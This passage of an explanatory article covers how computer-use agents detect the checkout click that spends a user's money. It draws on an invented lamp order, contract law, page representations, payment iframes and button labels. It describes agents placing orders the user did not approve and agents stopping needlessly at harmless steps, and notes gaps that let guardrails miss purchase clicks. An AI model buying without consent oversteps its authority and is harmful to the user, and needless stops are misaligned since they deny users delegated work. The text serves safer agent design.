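# How computer-use agents recognize that an on-screen action commits money

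## What happens during an online checkout, and when does the buyer become bound?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as ordering groceries or booking a table, by viewing a screen or web page and issuing clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. The safety document for that release, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), gives the example of buying a pair of shoes. The user states one task, and the agent searches for shoes, goes to the retailer's checkout page and completes the purchase. Only the last action spends the user's money, so an agent that is supposed to ask first has to recognize that action before taking it.

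The agent works in a loop. In the basic version that OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, sets out, the developer's program sends a task to the model, and the model usually begins by requesting a screenshot. It then returns one or more actions, for instance a click at a certain point on the screen. The program performs them in a real browser, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. (Some agents read a text version of the page, instead of the picture or alongside it.)

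The model chooses each click, but a program carries it out, so the program can still block a click after the model has chosen it. The model may also return several actions at once, and the program then runs them all before it takes the next screenshot. If one batch ticks a box accepting the terms and then clicks a button that places an order, the next screenshot comes too late to prevent the order.

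### A lamp for 48 euros

In this invented example, a buyer in France asks an agent to order a desk lamp for 48 euros, delivery included, from a small online shop. The shop runs on WooCommerce, a free plug-in that adds a shop to a WordPress website. WooCommerce's public documentation explains what the shop's server does at each stage. Its *Store API* lists the requests that a shopper's browser can send, with separate ones for adding an item to the cart, updating the customer's address, choosing a shipping rate and checking out. The agent needs eight clicks, with some typing in between.

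| Click | Label | What changes on the server | Does this click bind the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add to cart | The server puts the lamp in the cart for this browser session | No |
| 2 | Go to checkout | Nothing; the server sends the checkout page | No |
| 3 | Continue to delivery | The server saves the name and address | No |
| 4 | Standard delivery (free) | The server saves the delivery choice; the total stays at 48 euros | No |
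| 5 | Pay by card | The server saves the payment method and charges nothing | No |
| 6 | Review order | Nothing; the page shows the lamp, the address and the total | No |
| 7 | Place order | The server creates the order, reserves the lamp and attempts the payment | Yes |
| 8 | View receipt | Nothing; the server sends the details of the existing order | No, click 7 already did |

The first six clicks leave data on the server but don't create an order. According to WooCommerce's *Order Statuses*, current versions of its standard checkout keep what the customer has entered in a temporary session and create an order only when the customer clicks the final button (click 7). The order then moves from "draft" to "pending payment". Once the payment goes through, it becomes "processing", and the shopkeeper can pack the lamp. If the bank declines the card, the order becomes "failed" and the lamp goes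 back into stock. The agent cannot know in advance whether the bank will approve the card, so it has to treat click 7 as a purchase.

The server treats preparing an order and placing it as separate requests. WooCommerce's *Checkout API* describes one address that accepts three types of request. A GET request reads the checkout data, a PUT request updates it, and a POST request processes the order and attempts the payment. Clicks 5 and 7 can therefore send different types of request to the same address. An agent that works from the screen does not see the type before it clicks, because the browser sends the request only after the click.

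### Order, contract, authorization, collection

An online checkout involves four events. The buyer submits an order, a contract of sale forms between buyer and shop, the card issuer authorizes the charge by approving the amount before anyone collects it, and finally the shop collects the money. In a simple card purchase, all four may happen within a few seconds. Some large sellers work roughly this way. Samsung's customer help page *Will payment be taken before I have received my order* puts payment at the moment the customer places the order. Other shops spread the events over days.

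When an online contract forms depends on national law and the shop's terms. Rösler (2012), in *E Commerce*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, explains that the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 leaves the rules on contract formation to the member states. Drafts of the directive referred to when a contract forms, but the final text deals only with the order and its acknowledgement. The directive does require shops to explain the technical steps that lead to a contract and to let customers correct errors before ordering. Britain copied that duty into *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002*.

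In France, the buyer becomes bound on the second of two clicks. DGCCRF's *Achat sur internet* (2023), a guidance sheet from the French consumer-protection authority, describes consent as a double click: the buyer checks the order with the first click and can still change it, then confirms it for good with the second, which concludes the contract. In the lamp example, these are clicks 6 and 7. Under a matching rule in the French Civil Code, which French Business Law's *Article 1127-2* gives in English, the contract is valid only if the buyer could check the details and the total price, and correct mistakes, before confirming.

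On Amazon's British shop, the contract forms later. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025), an order is only an offer to buy. Amazon acknowledges the order by email, but accepts the offer only when it dispatches the goods and sends a second email. If the order ships in two parcels, there are two contracts. The customer can cancel most products free of charge until the dispatch email goes out.

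Amazon has invoked its terms to cancel an order placed at a wrong price. Out-Law, a legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes an order for an iPaq handheld computer that Amazon's British site had listed at £7.32. Amazon emailed the purchase details shortly after the order, cancelled it the next day and took no payment. Under Amazon's terms at the time, the contract formed at dispatch. Out-Law considered the automatic email vital because the buyer's case depended on whether it counted as acceptance.

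A buyer can also be bound to an order before any contract exists. Section 145 in the German Civil Code's *Title 3. Contract* binds anyone who makes an offer, unless that person has excluded this. The offer lapses only when it is refused or the time for accepting it runs out. So where German law applies and the shop's terms treat an order as an offer, the buyer cannot withdraw the order while the shop decides whether to accept it, apart from any consumer cancellation rights. Amazon's terms are milder because they allow free cancellation.

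When a card payment is authorized, the issuer sets the amount aside on the customer's card, and the merchant later either collects it or lets the hold expire. In the standard example from the payment processor Stripe's merchant guide, *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hotel authorizes the full bill before the guest arrives and collects it when the guest leaves. For online card payments, the hold typically lasts seven days. If the merchant hasn't collected the money by then, the issuer releases it.

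If the buyer had ordered the lamp from Amazon's British site, the four events would not all have happened at once. Suppose the agent places the order on Monday. According to Amazon's help page *Authorisations*, the bank then reserves the price without charging it. On Thursday Amazon ships the lamp, which forms the contract, and notifies the bank that it can charge the card. If the buyer cancelled on Tuesday, no contract would form, Amazon would not collect the money, and the reserved amount would be available again within about a week. For an order of several items, Amazon may request a single authorization and collect the full amount once everything has shipped or five days after the order, whichever comes first. On that wording, a customer could pay for an item before it ships, and so before the contract for it exists.

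Other payment methods do not fit the card pattern. Stripe lists iDEAL, a Dutch method for paying from a bank account, among those that cannot separate authorization from collection. Afterpay, which splits a price into instalments, takes the first instalment at authorization and refunds it if the merchant never collects. In WooCommerce's example, the same final request succeeds with a cheque as the payment method, and the server puts the order "on hold" although nobody has authorized or collected any money.

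### The commitment step and two ways to get it wrong

The buyer performs only the first of the four events. The others happen in the shop's and the bank's systems, sometimes hours or days later, and no button marks them. On Amazon's site, for example, the contract is formed when a warehouse ships the parcel, so an agent waiting for that moment would have no on-screen action to stop at. The useful boundary for an agent is therefore the commitment step, the single action after which the buyer owes money or money is taken without any further action by the buyer. For the lamp, it is click 7. If the buyer pays by card, the money then leaves the account unless somebody intervenes. A buyer paying by cheque still has to write it, but already owes the price if the click concluded the contract, as it does in France.

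Placing an order on Amazon commits money under the definition, even though the customer can cancel free of charge until dispatch, because the definition concerns what happens if nobody does anything more. In this case, a lamp is delivered and the customer's card is charged. If there is a problem charging the chosen payment method, Amazon's terms allow the company to charge any other valid one on the account. The customer may not yet be committed under contract law, but cancelling takes a new decision, and a user who does not know that the agent has ordered will not make it.

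An agent can make two errors about this step. It can mistake "Place order" for a button that only leads to another page, and so buy a lamp for a user who may only have wanted to know the total with delivery. It can also stop unnecessarily, for instance by asking at "Review order" whether it may spend 48 euros when the click would only have displayed a summary. Each unnecessary stop takes the user a few seconds, and with enough of them the user has little reason left to delegate the task.

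An agent can stop early without making the second kind of error. OpenAI advises developers to have the agent ask immediately before it confirms a financial transaction. It also advises having the agent ask before it types sensitive data, including financial information, into a form, unless the user has specifically approved that use. An agent that follows this advice may pause at the card fields, well before click 7. As long as it asks about sharing the card number, it has not mistaken the form for the purchase.

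A system can be judged by its recall, which is the share of true commitment steps it flags, and by its false alarms, which are harmless clicks it flags as commitments. Suppose the agent buys the lamp ten times, which takes 80 clicks: ten on "Place order" and 70 harmless ones. It flags nine of the ten "Place order" clicks, so its recall is 90 percent. It also flags "Review order" all ten times and "Pay by card" four times, which makes 14 false alarms. These are only 20 percent of the harmless clicks but more than half of its 23 flags, because harmless clicks are so much more common than commitments.

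Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This agent is right about 65 of the 80 clicks, or 81 percent. An agent that never flagged anything would be right about 70 of them, almost 88 percent, but would place all ten orders without asking. An agent that flagged every click would have perfect recall and 70 false alarms. A test has to report both recall and false alarms, because either one alone can look excellent for a useless system. OpenAI used recall in a related but wider sense for Operator, as the share of cases needing a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. Those cases included sending an email as well as completing a purchase.

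### Why the click itself gives no warning

A program that buys through a shop's programming interface has to send the one request that processes the order, so the purchase is easy to identify. Agents that work through the screen have no such command. The built-in tool that OpenAI describes offers nine actions, none specific to buying: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot.

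In the lamp shop, "Review order" and "Place order" could easily sit in the same corner of two successive pages. The agent would then click the same coordinates twice, and the first click would open a summary while the second would spend 48 euros. Pressing Enter is no safer, since on many forms it has the same effect as clicking the button. The agent can't distinguish the two cases by the action alone, so it has to use the page around the button, the steps that led there and the user's request.

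## What does an agent see when it looks at a payment page?

Before click 7, the agent has to work out from the page that "Place order" will spend 48 euros. A browser can represent the page as a DOM, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and an agent usually receives only one or two of these.

The DOM (Document Object Model) is the browser's tree of a page's elements. The browser builds it from the HTML that the shop sends, and scripts can change it afterwards. The browser derives the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers, programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The accessibility tree keeps each element's role, name and state (for example, a button named "Place order" that is currently inactive) and drops most of the rest. A screenshot is a picture of the part of the page that fits in the browser window.

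### The lamp's last button in three forms

A simplified version of the code around the button might look like this:

```html
<p>Total: €48.00</p>
<form action="/checkout/place-order" method="post">
  <button type="submit" class="main">Place order</button>
</form>
```

The accessibility tree reduces the button to its role and name. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents a tool with which the company's Claude models operate a web browser. In its format each element takes one line, and the lamp's button would be:

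```
button "Place order" [ref_31]
```

The tag at the end is a reference. To click the button, the model sends the reference back, and the developer's program looks up the matching element.

In a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, the same button is an orange rectangle near the lower right corner, with "Place order" in white letters. The total is above it in bold, and a small grey "Back to cart" is below it. No data in the image identifies the rectangle as a button, so the model has to recognize it by its appearance. The model then outputs the point where the program should click, such as 1,040 pixels across and 610 down.

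| Information about the page | DOM | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words "Place order" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where a form sends the buyer's data | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the button is active | Yes | Yes, unless the tool leaves out states | Sometimes, from a paler colour |
| Which field takes the card number | Yes, from its autofill attribute | From its name | From its printed label |
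| The button's size and colour | Only through separate style rules | No | Yes |
| Words inside an image | Only if the shop supplies a text version | Only if the shop supplies a text version | Yes |
| Which of two overlapping elements is on top | Hard to work out | No | Yes |
| A total further down the page | Yes | Depends on the tool's settings | Not until the agent scrolls |

### What the code adds

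An agent that reads the DOM can sometimes tell in advance which type of request a click will send. In the lamp's code, `method="post"` means the button sends a POST request, the type WooCommerce uses to process an order, and `action` gives the URL that will receive it. Neither attribute proves that the click makes a purchase, because shops also use POST forms to save delivery addresses, and the URL may have a neutral name such as "/step/4". On many checkouts, a script catches the click and sends the request itself, so the form's attributes may be missing or irrelevant.

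The type of element is a weaker clue. A link normally fetches another page, while a button of type "submit" sends the form that contains it. If "Review order" is a link and "Place order" is a submit button, the element type distinguishes them even if they appear at the same coordinates on successive pages. But a checkout that runs entirely on scripts may use the same kind of button for both.

Card fields often carry a label for browser autofill, such as `autocomplete="cc-number"` for the card number and `cc-csc` for the security code. These labels are the same in every language, so an agent can use them to identify a payment form on a Finnish site as well as on an English one. But they mark where the buyer enters a card, which in the lamp shop is two clicks before the purchase. A returning customer with a saved card may never see a card field. When the fields do appear, they often sit in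 a frame from another web address, so they are not in the outer page's DOM.

The code also shows whether a button works yet. A shop may use the `disabled` attribute to keep "Place order" inactive until the buyer ticks a box accepting the terms. An agent that clicks the inactive button and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the button is harmless, when the same click would place the order once the agent has ticked the box.

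Anthropic's tool can also list a page's network requests, including the type of each, if the developer turns this function on. The list covers only requests the browser has already sent, so it could help confirm that an order went out, but the agent can't use it to tell beforehand that an action will send one.

Few agents receive the whole tree, because large pages contain a lot of text and providers charge by the amount a model reads. Anthropic tells developers to cap each reading at 50,000 characters, and its tool reads 15 levels deep by default. Cloudflare's online browser service for developers has an option that returns only "semantically meaningful" elements (Cloudflare, 2026). Trimming can remove the evidence that a click costs money. Anthropic's tool, for example, has a filter that returns only the visible interactive elements, such as buttons, links and fields. On the lamp page,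 this filter would keep "Place order" but drop the total, because the total is plain text.

### What the picture adds, and what it loses

Size and colour show which action the shop expects the buyer to take next. In the screenshot, the orange rectangle is clearly the main button, and "Back to cart" is a way to leave the page. The accessibility tree lists both as plain entries, one after the other. The DOM contains the class name "main", but the colour comes from style rules elsewhere, which an agent reading the HTML may not have.

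Some shops draw the words on a button as part of an image. A person or a model that receives the screenshot can read "Buy now" on the button, but the code may contain only the image's file name. A canvas, an area where a script paints pixels directly, causes the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic lists canvas interfaces, embedded video and elements inside frames from other web addresses among the content that often has no useful entry in the tree. Claude has to use screenshots and coordinates for these instead.

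An overlay such as a cookie banner can also cover "Place order" while the DOM still contains the button, complete and active. The screenshot shows the banner, and a click at those coordinates lands on it. A dialog headed "Confirm your purchase" may open over a page whose code is otherwise unchanged, and an agent reading a long tree may not realize that the buyer can now use only the dialog.

Screenshots also lose detail, mostly through shrinking. According to Anthropic, when its programming tool Claude Code operates a 16-inch MacBook Pro, it reduces each screenshot from 3,456 by 2,234 pixels to roughly 1,372 by 887. Letters 24 pixels high end up less than 10 pixels high, and a line such as "We charge your card today" often appears in the smallest type on the page. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display that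 shrinks to about 5 pixels. A zoom function can help by letting the model request an enlarged crop, but the model must first detect that there may be something to read.

Shrinking the screenshot can also make a click miss even when the model chose the right target. Suppose the screen is 1,920 pixels wide and the screenshot 1,280. The model picks "Edit address" at 800 across and 400 down in the screenshot. The program has to multiply both numbers by 1.5 and click at 1,200 and 600. If it doesn't, the click lands far up and to the left of the target. A check based only on the model's intended target would approve this click even if it landed on "Place order".

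A screenshot can also miss something a person at the computer would see. According to Anthropic, some dropdown menus belong to the operating system instead of the page, so a capture of the browser window leaves them out. In the lamp shop, this could be the menu offering free standard delivery and express delivery for 12 euros. The agent would have to set the option by keyboard or through the DOM and check the total again.

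### Ordinary pages that cause errors

Even an honest shop's page can mislead an agent, most simply when the total is below the visible area. Suppose a lamp shop puts a "Continue" button at the top of its review page and the order summary, with its 48-euro total, underneath. In a small window, the screenshot shows the button but not the total, so the click looks like one more step. Reading the accessibility tree doesn't automatically solve this. By default, Anthropic's tool returns only visible elements, and the model has to ask for "all" to get the rest. Google's sample instructions for a phone agent include scrolling down to see everything before deciding that something isn't available. Doing the same before clicking a button on a checkout page would help.

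A button may show only an icon, such as a padlock or a shopping bag, with no text. Unless the shop has added a name in the code, the button has an empty name in the accessibility tree. The DOM may contain a helpful class name such as "pay-btn", or a meaningless one. The screenshot shows the icon, but it may be ambiguous, because a shopping bag can mean "view cart" on one site and "buy" on another.

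Developers can also build a button from a generic element such as a `div`, a plain HTML container with no function of its own, by adding styling and a script. Unless they also add a role, the accessibility tree still lists the element as a container or as text, and a tool that returns only interactive elements may leave it out. If the lamp shop had built "Place order" this way, the model might receive "Back to cart" as the only control on the page. A guardrail (a separate model or rule that checks a proposed action before the program carries it out) would also miss the purchase if it examined only clicks on elements with the button role. The DOM doesn't always help, because scripts usually attach their functions to elements without leaving a trace in the HTML.

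Hidden buttons can mislead agents that read a page's code. Many sites include one button for phones and one for desktop screens, and style rules hide whichever doesn't fit. Some checkouts also load every step at once, so the DOM of the lamp shop's address page might already contain "Place order" in a section that is hidden until the buyer reaches it. An agent that searches the code for purchase wording would then raise a false alarm on the address form. The accessibility tree leaves out elements that the page hides completely, but it can keep elements that are only transparent or positioned off the screen. The screenshot shows only the button that the buyer can see.

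The page can also change in the few seconds between the screenshot and the click. For example, the agent might choose "Review order" in the lower right corner while a script is still calculating delivery. When the script finishes, the page moves to the last step by itself, and "Place order" appears in the same corner. The program then clicks the coordinates it received and places the order.

References avoid part of this problem. If a banner loads late and pushes the button down the page, the reference still leads to the button, whereas the old coordinates lead to whatever has taken its place. Anthropic treats a reference as valid until the tab loads another page or the DOM "changes materially". After that, the program should return an error so that the model reads the page again. But a script can change a button's label from "Continue" to "Pay €48.00" without replacing the element, and whether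 that invalidates the reference depends on how the developer wrote the program.

A model that plans a batch of actions from one look at the page is more likely to act on an outdated view. Anthropic warns that if one action in a batch misses its target, the rest proceed on outdated assumptions. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide to the version that operates a whole desktop, recommends that applications that ask a person to confirm consequential actions make that check before each action in a batch.

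Google's sample code gives a page up to five seconds to load after each action, pauses for another second and then takes the next screenshot. This wait helps only with pages that are still loading, because a page can also change while the model processes the screenshot. OpenAI tells developers to give the model a current observation before it acts if the state of the screen is unknown. A stricter program could look up the element under the pointer just before every click and cancel the click if the element's label had changed.

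### Which view current tools use

Google relies most on the screenshot. Its tool sends the Gemini model a screenshot and the page's web address, and the model replies with coordinates on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which the program converts to pixels. On a checkout page, the web address can also help if it contains a word such as "review" or "payment". Working from screenshots also lets the model operate phone and desktop apps that have no DOM. In June, Quiros (2026) announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the function, previously available only in a separate model, had become part of the main Flash model.

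Anthropic's desktop tool relies on screenshots and coordinates alone, while its browser tool combines screenshots with the accessibility tree. Anthropic recommends using element references from the tree wherever it is usable, partly because reading the tree often costs less than processing an image. Anthropic tells users that its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, asks for one permission to read the text of web pages and another to control the browser.

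OpenAI offers a built-in tool that works from screenshots and a separate set of browser functions for reading page text and using the page's controls. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, OpenAI recommends having the model write code to operate the browser. This code can inspect the DOM, take screenshots and perform several clicks in one run.

With code execution, the program receives a script instead of a single proposed click, and any line of the script may make the purchase. A guardrail or a person can spot the purchase if the model wrote that line to click a button named "Place order", but if the line clicks at the coordinates (1040, 610), they need the screenshot to tell what it does.

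Tools that connect a model to a browser often describe the page in text. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, has a connector for AI agents that uses the accessibility tree, so the model doesn't need to process images. Its makers say that this avoids the ambiguity of screenshots. The tree makes clear which element the agent is clicking, but the agent can still be unsure what the click will do. gptme's *How to Automate GUIs with Computer Use*, the guide for an open-source agent, also recommends the tree for websites, reserving screenshots for canvas, layout checks and pages full of images.

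CAMEL-AI, an open-source agent project, offers a text list of elements and a screenshot with a mark on each clickable element, a method called set-of-marks (SoM). The marks link the screenshot to the list, so the model can judge a button by its appearance and still click it by reference. The toolkit treats a button and the icon and word inside it as one element, so the model doesn't have to choose between three overlapping marks.

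### Does one view work better?

Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a small model that works from screenshots, reports scores for agents of both kinds. The table shows a selection of these scores, given as the percentage of tasks completed on four collections of web tasks, averaged over three runs. DeepShop consists of shopping tasks.

| Agent | Input | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
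|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SoM | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.1 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | SoM | 65.1 | 34.6 | 16.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | Screenshot | 70.9 | 42.9 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| Fara-7B | Screenshot | 73.5 | 34.1 | 26.2 | 38.4 |

The table doesn't show whether SoM or screenshots work better, because the models differ as well as the inputs. GPT-5 with SoM beats OpenAI's screenshot model by 15 to 35 points, but it also beats GPT-4o with SoM by 23 to 33 points. The screenshot models score higher than GPT-4o with SoM on most of the tests. Fara-7B, a small screenshot model, beats it on three of the four and trails by half a point on the other. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much in these results as the choice of input. To separate the two effects, somebody would have to run one model on the same tasks with each input in turn. The scores also date from November 2025,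 before GPT-6 Astra and the other models that developers now use.

Task completion is also a poor measure of whether an agent recognizes a purchase. An agent can find the right lamp and put it in the cart without knowing what "Place order" would do. The WebGuard benchmark, which compares text and image input for judging the risk of a click, comes closer to measuring this.

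## What happens when the card fields sit inside an embedded frame?

On many checkouts, the fields for the card number and security code are on a small page that the shop embeds from a payment provider such as Stripe, Adyen or Braintree. Because the embedded page comes from another web address, it is a cross-origin frame, and neither scripts on the shop's page nor some agents can read its contents.

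### Why shops use a provider's frame

Every shop that accepts cards has to comply with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, and confirm each year that it does. Handling card numbers directly makes this expensive. According to Stripe's *Integration security guide*, a shop that does so may have to meet more than 300 security controls. According to Adyen's *PCI DSS compliance guide*, a shop that collects raw card data on its own page must complete Questionnaire D, the most extensive self-assessment. A shop that embeds Adyen's form can normally complete the shorter Questionnaire A, because the buyer's browser encrypts the card details and the shop has no key to decrypt them.

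PCI SSC, the council that maintains the standard, explains in *How is the payment page determined for SAQ A merchants using iframe?* (2016) that every element for capturing card data has to be inside the frame, while unrelated content can stay on the shop's page. Sample code for Braintree, a payment processor owned by PayPal, follows this division. In PayPal's *Setup and Integration*, the shop's page contains the labels, three empty containers and a "Pay" button, and Braintree's script fills the containers with its own fields. The button that commits the money can therefore stay on the shop's page even though the card data never reaches that page.

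A shop can also avoid the frame by sending the buyer to a payment page on the provider's own site, which has a small regulatory advantage. Since spring 2025, shops that use the short questionnaire have had to confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks, according to Adyen's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire A eligibility*. PCI SSC's *How does an e-commerce merchant meet the SAQ A eligibility criteria* applies this condition only to shops that embed a payment form. The provider's own page is also simpler for an agent, because the card fields belong to the page that the browser has open.

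About 20 percent of payment forms span several origins, according to an undated figure in *Autofill across iframes*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The figure probably leaves out forms that sit entirely in one provider's frame, since these have a single origin, so the share of checkouts with a payment frame may be higher.

### What the same-origin policy blocks

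The browser's same-origin policy prevents a script from reading a page with a different origin, meaning a different protocol, domain or port. Without it, a malicious site could embed a visitor's online bank in a frame and read the balance. The policy doesn't restrict the browser itself or a program that controls the browser from outside.

The lamp shop could easily have its card fields in an embedded frame. WooCommerce's *Is the Stripe extension PCI compliant?* explains that the extension collects card data in a Stripe frame, although customers may think they are typing into the shop's site. Suppose the card fields are on the shop's last page, just above "Place order", and the agent has entered a test card number and expiry date but not the security code.

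Some agent tools work by running a script in the shop's page. Such a tool might report:

```
text "Total: €48.00"
iframe "Secure payment input frame" (contents unavailable)
button "Place order" [ref_31]
```

Other tools control the browser through its debugging interface, the connection that developers' inspection tools use. They can attach to each frame separately and combine the results:

```
text "Total: €48.00"
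iframe "Secure payment input frame"
  textbox "Card number" value="4242 4242 4242 4242" [f1::ref_4]
  textbox "Expiry date" value="04 / 29" [f1::ref_5]
  textbox "Security code" value="" [f1::ref_6]
button "Place order" [ref_31]
```

In a screenshot, card fields inside an embedded frame look the same as fields the shop built itself, because shops usually style the frame to match the page. An agent that works only from screenshots therefore can't tell who receives the card number. This matters when the agent asks to share sensitive data, because OpenAI advises developers to have it name the recipient. If a lamp shop embeds Stripe's card fields, the agent would probably name the shop, although the recipient is Stripe.

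A script in the outer page can still read the frame's own tag, which includes its address and often a title. Loadster, a load-testing company, notes that Stripe's frames tend to have random identifiers but keep a consistent title, such as "Secure card number input frame". The tag may also list permissions. In *Support Apple Pay in cross-origin iframes with allow=payment attribute*, a bug report for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, Brad (2021) asked for Apple Pay to work in frames that carry a payment permission. The developers have since marked the request as fixed. Chrome is due to start warning users this month, in version 153, when autofill would fill a field in a frame where autofill is disabled. This gives shops a reason to add an autofill permission to their payment frames, which an agent could read from the outer page. Neither permission shows that a particular click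 will charge the card.

### Where the fields and the button can be

In the lamp example, the card fields are inside the frame and the button is outside. A shop would normally set up Stripe's Payment Element, a form for entering payment details, this way. The agent can read the total and "Place order" on the shop's page, so it has the best evidence of a purchase even if it can't read the frame. It goes wrong only if it has to find a card field before treating a page as a payment page.

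The frame can also contain the whole payment form. Stripe's *Payment element FAQ* explains that Stripe's embedded checkout form shows an order total and a submit button, unlike the Payment Element. The shop's own page might then contain little more than a logo and a frame. An agent that reads only the outer page would find neither "Place order" nor "€48.00", and the web address would still be the shop's.

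The agent could still click the button by its position in a screenshot, because the browser delivers a click to whatever is at that point. A guardrail might look up the element under the pointer to identify the target, but from the outer page this lookup returns the frame itself, whether the pointer is on "Place order" or on a harmless "Change card" link. A program that cancels a click when the target's label has changed would not detect a change inside the frame, because the frame's name stays the same.

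Some providers put each field in a separate frame. Braintree describes its Hosted Fields as a coordinated set of frames with one input in each. Shops can also split the form between their own page and frames. In an example from Google's Chrome for Developers site, the cardholder's name and the expiry date are on the shop's page, while the card number and security code are in frames. An agent reading only the outer page would find two ordinary fields, fill them in and wrongly conclude that the form was complete.

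A frame can also contain another frame. Stripe's *Payment Element integration best practices* advises against placing its form inside another frame, because some payment methods have to send the buyer to another page to confirm the payment. Some businesses have done it anyway. *Stripe payment form blocked in Iframes*, a help page from the booking-software company elloha, concerns customers who had embedded elloha's booking engine in their own websites. Stripe's form, nested inside the embedded booking engine, did not work there, so visitors couldn't enter a card.

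Where nesting works, a hotel's page might contain only photos and a frame. That frame would hold the room, the price and the "Book" button, and a second frame inside it would hold the card fields. A tool that opens only the first level would find the button but no card fields.

### Closed shadow roots

A similar gap can occur without a second website. A shadow root is a separate tree of elements that a script attaches to one element of the page, so that a component such as a date picker can have its own structure and styles. Other scripts can enter an open root through that element, but if the root is closed, the browser returns an empty value. The two barriers can also occur together, since stripe-elements, a third-party component, lets developers use Stripe's payment script inside shadow roots.

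In the lamp shop, "Place order" itself could be in a closed shadow root. A script that lists the page's buttons would not find it, and a lookup at the pointer's position would return only the component's outer element. A screenshot would still show the button. The browser's accessibility tree normally includes it, and a tool can read inside the root through the debugging interface.

### Mistakes that follow from a hidden card form

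An agent or a guardrail might decide whether a page takes payment by searching its code for a card field, for instance one with the autofill label `cc-number`. If the card number field is inside a frame, a search of the outer page's code won't find it. Based on Chromium's figure, this search could miss up to about a fifth of payment forms, plus those that are entirely inside one frame.

Searching every frame for card fields would help, except when the buyer pays with a saved card or through Link, Stripe's service for storing payment details. Stripe's *The Element* also lets a shop start with the form collapsed and no payment method selected. Even an agent that can see the whole page has to judge these checkouts by the button, the total and the earlier steps.

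The frame can also contain the terms the buyer is agreeing to. By default, Stripe's form shows mandates and other legal agreements when a payment method requires them. For a direct debit, the mandate authorizes the shop to take money from the buyer's bank account. An agent that reads only the outer page would miss these terms.

An agent that can read only the outer page also has trouble telling whether the card details are complete. It might type the number twice, or ask the user for a card that the browser has already filled in. It might also click "Place order" without the security code, get an error message and wrongly conclude that the button is harmless, as it might with an inactive button.

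Some information about the form does reach the shop's page. According to Stripe's *Other Elements*, its individual card fields add classes such as `StripeElement--empty`, `StripeElement--invalid` and `StripeElement--complete` to their containers in the outer page, unless the shop chooses other names. An agent that reads the DOM could use these classes to check whether a field is empty, invalid or complete without reading the card number.

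Stripe also notifies the shop's own script when the form changes. The sample code in Stripe's *Element events* uses this notice to activate the payment button once the form is complete. On a shop that follows the sample, an active "Place order" button suggests that the details have been entered. But "complete" means only that the input is potentially valid, so the bank may still decline the card. Other shops may keep the button active all the time.

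A screenshot usually shows whether the card fields are empty. It also shows when the form has failed to load. *Empty payment element iframe, possible race condition* (EML, 2023) describes this happening to a developer whose customers occasionally got an empty Stripe frame. The outer page would have contained the same tag whether or not the form loaded. But Stripe also lets a shop make the payment form read-only without changing its appearance, so an agent relying on screenshots may keep typing into fields that accept nothing.

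### How agent tools handle frames today

Current tools differ in whether they read frames, and some do so only when explicitly instructed. Playwright can click and fill fields in frames from other origins, but Hyperping, a website-monitoring company, says in a tutorial that a script Playwright runs on the parent page can't reach into them. The company also warns that some payment providers' frames detect automation and change their behaviour or block input.

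The distinction between the outer page and the frame affects agents that write their own code. In OpenAI's JavaScript setup for code execution, the model controls the browser and the page through Playwright. If it writes a line that searches the outer page for a card field, the search finds nothing. To find the field, the model has to write code that enters the frame, and it may not recognize that this step is needed.

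DevBridge, a connector that lets AI models operate a browser, puts the contents of all frames into one accessibility tree and adds the frame's number to each reference, as in the second listing above. When the debugging interface can't reach a frame directly, DevBridge injects a script into it. Anthropic's browser tool falls back on screenshots for such frames.

The debugging route can't be taken for granted outside Chrome. In November 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reported in *Browser* (2025) that its internal browser could not select elements in a frame to add them to the agent's chat. Cursor's staff called this a known limitation and suggested using Chrome instead. In an undated forum post, *Getting Blocked a frame with origin "&lt;HostURL&gt;" from accessing a cross-origin frame*, a tester describes getting the same-origin error when an automated test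 tried to enter a Stripe card frame in Safari on an iPhone.

A tool can also crash just after the purchase click, as a test did in *Getting a panic error in test after clicking "Place order" button*, an older thread about the load-testing tool k6. The error message shows that the tool had failed to attach to a frame, and one user got the error only when the browser ran without a visible window. If a shopping agent crashed at that point, the order might already have gone through, and a restarted agent could place it again.

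Some developers have written test tasks for frames. Glama, a directory of AI tools, lists an example for the open-source framework browser-use in which the agent has to click a button on a test page and report the text from a frame on another site. The example gives no success rate and doesn't involve a purchase.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of frames on how often agents miss a purchase. A test would need to run the same agent on two identical-looking versions of a checkout, one with the card fields on the shop's page and one with them in a frame, and count the missed purchases and false alarms for each. The bug reports are a poor substitute because they concern whether a tool can reach the fields. In the lamp shop, an agent could fail to reach any card field and still recognize "Place order" as a purchase, since the button and the total are on the outer page.

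## What can an agent infer from the words on a button?

The lamp shop's last button is easy to recognize because its label, "Place order", describes the act that commits the money. Another shop could label the same button "Pay €48.00", "Continue" or "Checkout", and clicking it would have the same effect. Checkout labels fall roughly into four kinds.

| What the label names | Examples | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
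|---|---|---|---|
| A payment | "Pay €48.00", "Pay now" | Money will probably move | Whether a payment provider's page comes first |
| An order | "Place order", "Confirm order" | The shop will probably treat the click as an order | The amount, and when the shop collects it |
| Only progress | "Continue", "Next", "Confirm", "Complete" | The current step ends | Whether another step follows |
| A stage | "Checkout" | The click has to do with buying | Whether it opens the checkout or finishes it |

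### Labels that name a payment or an order

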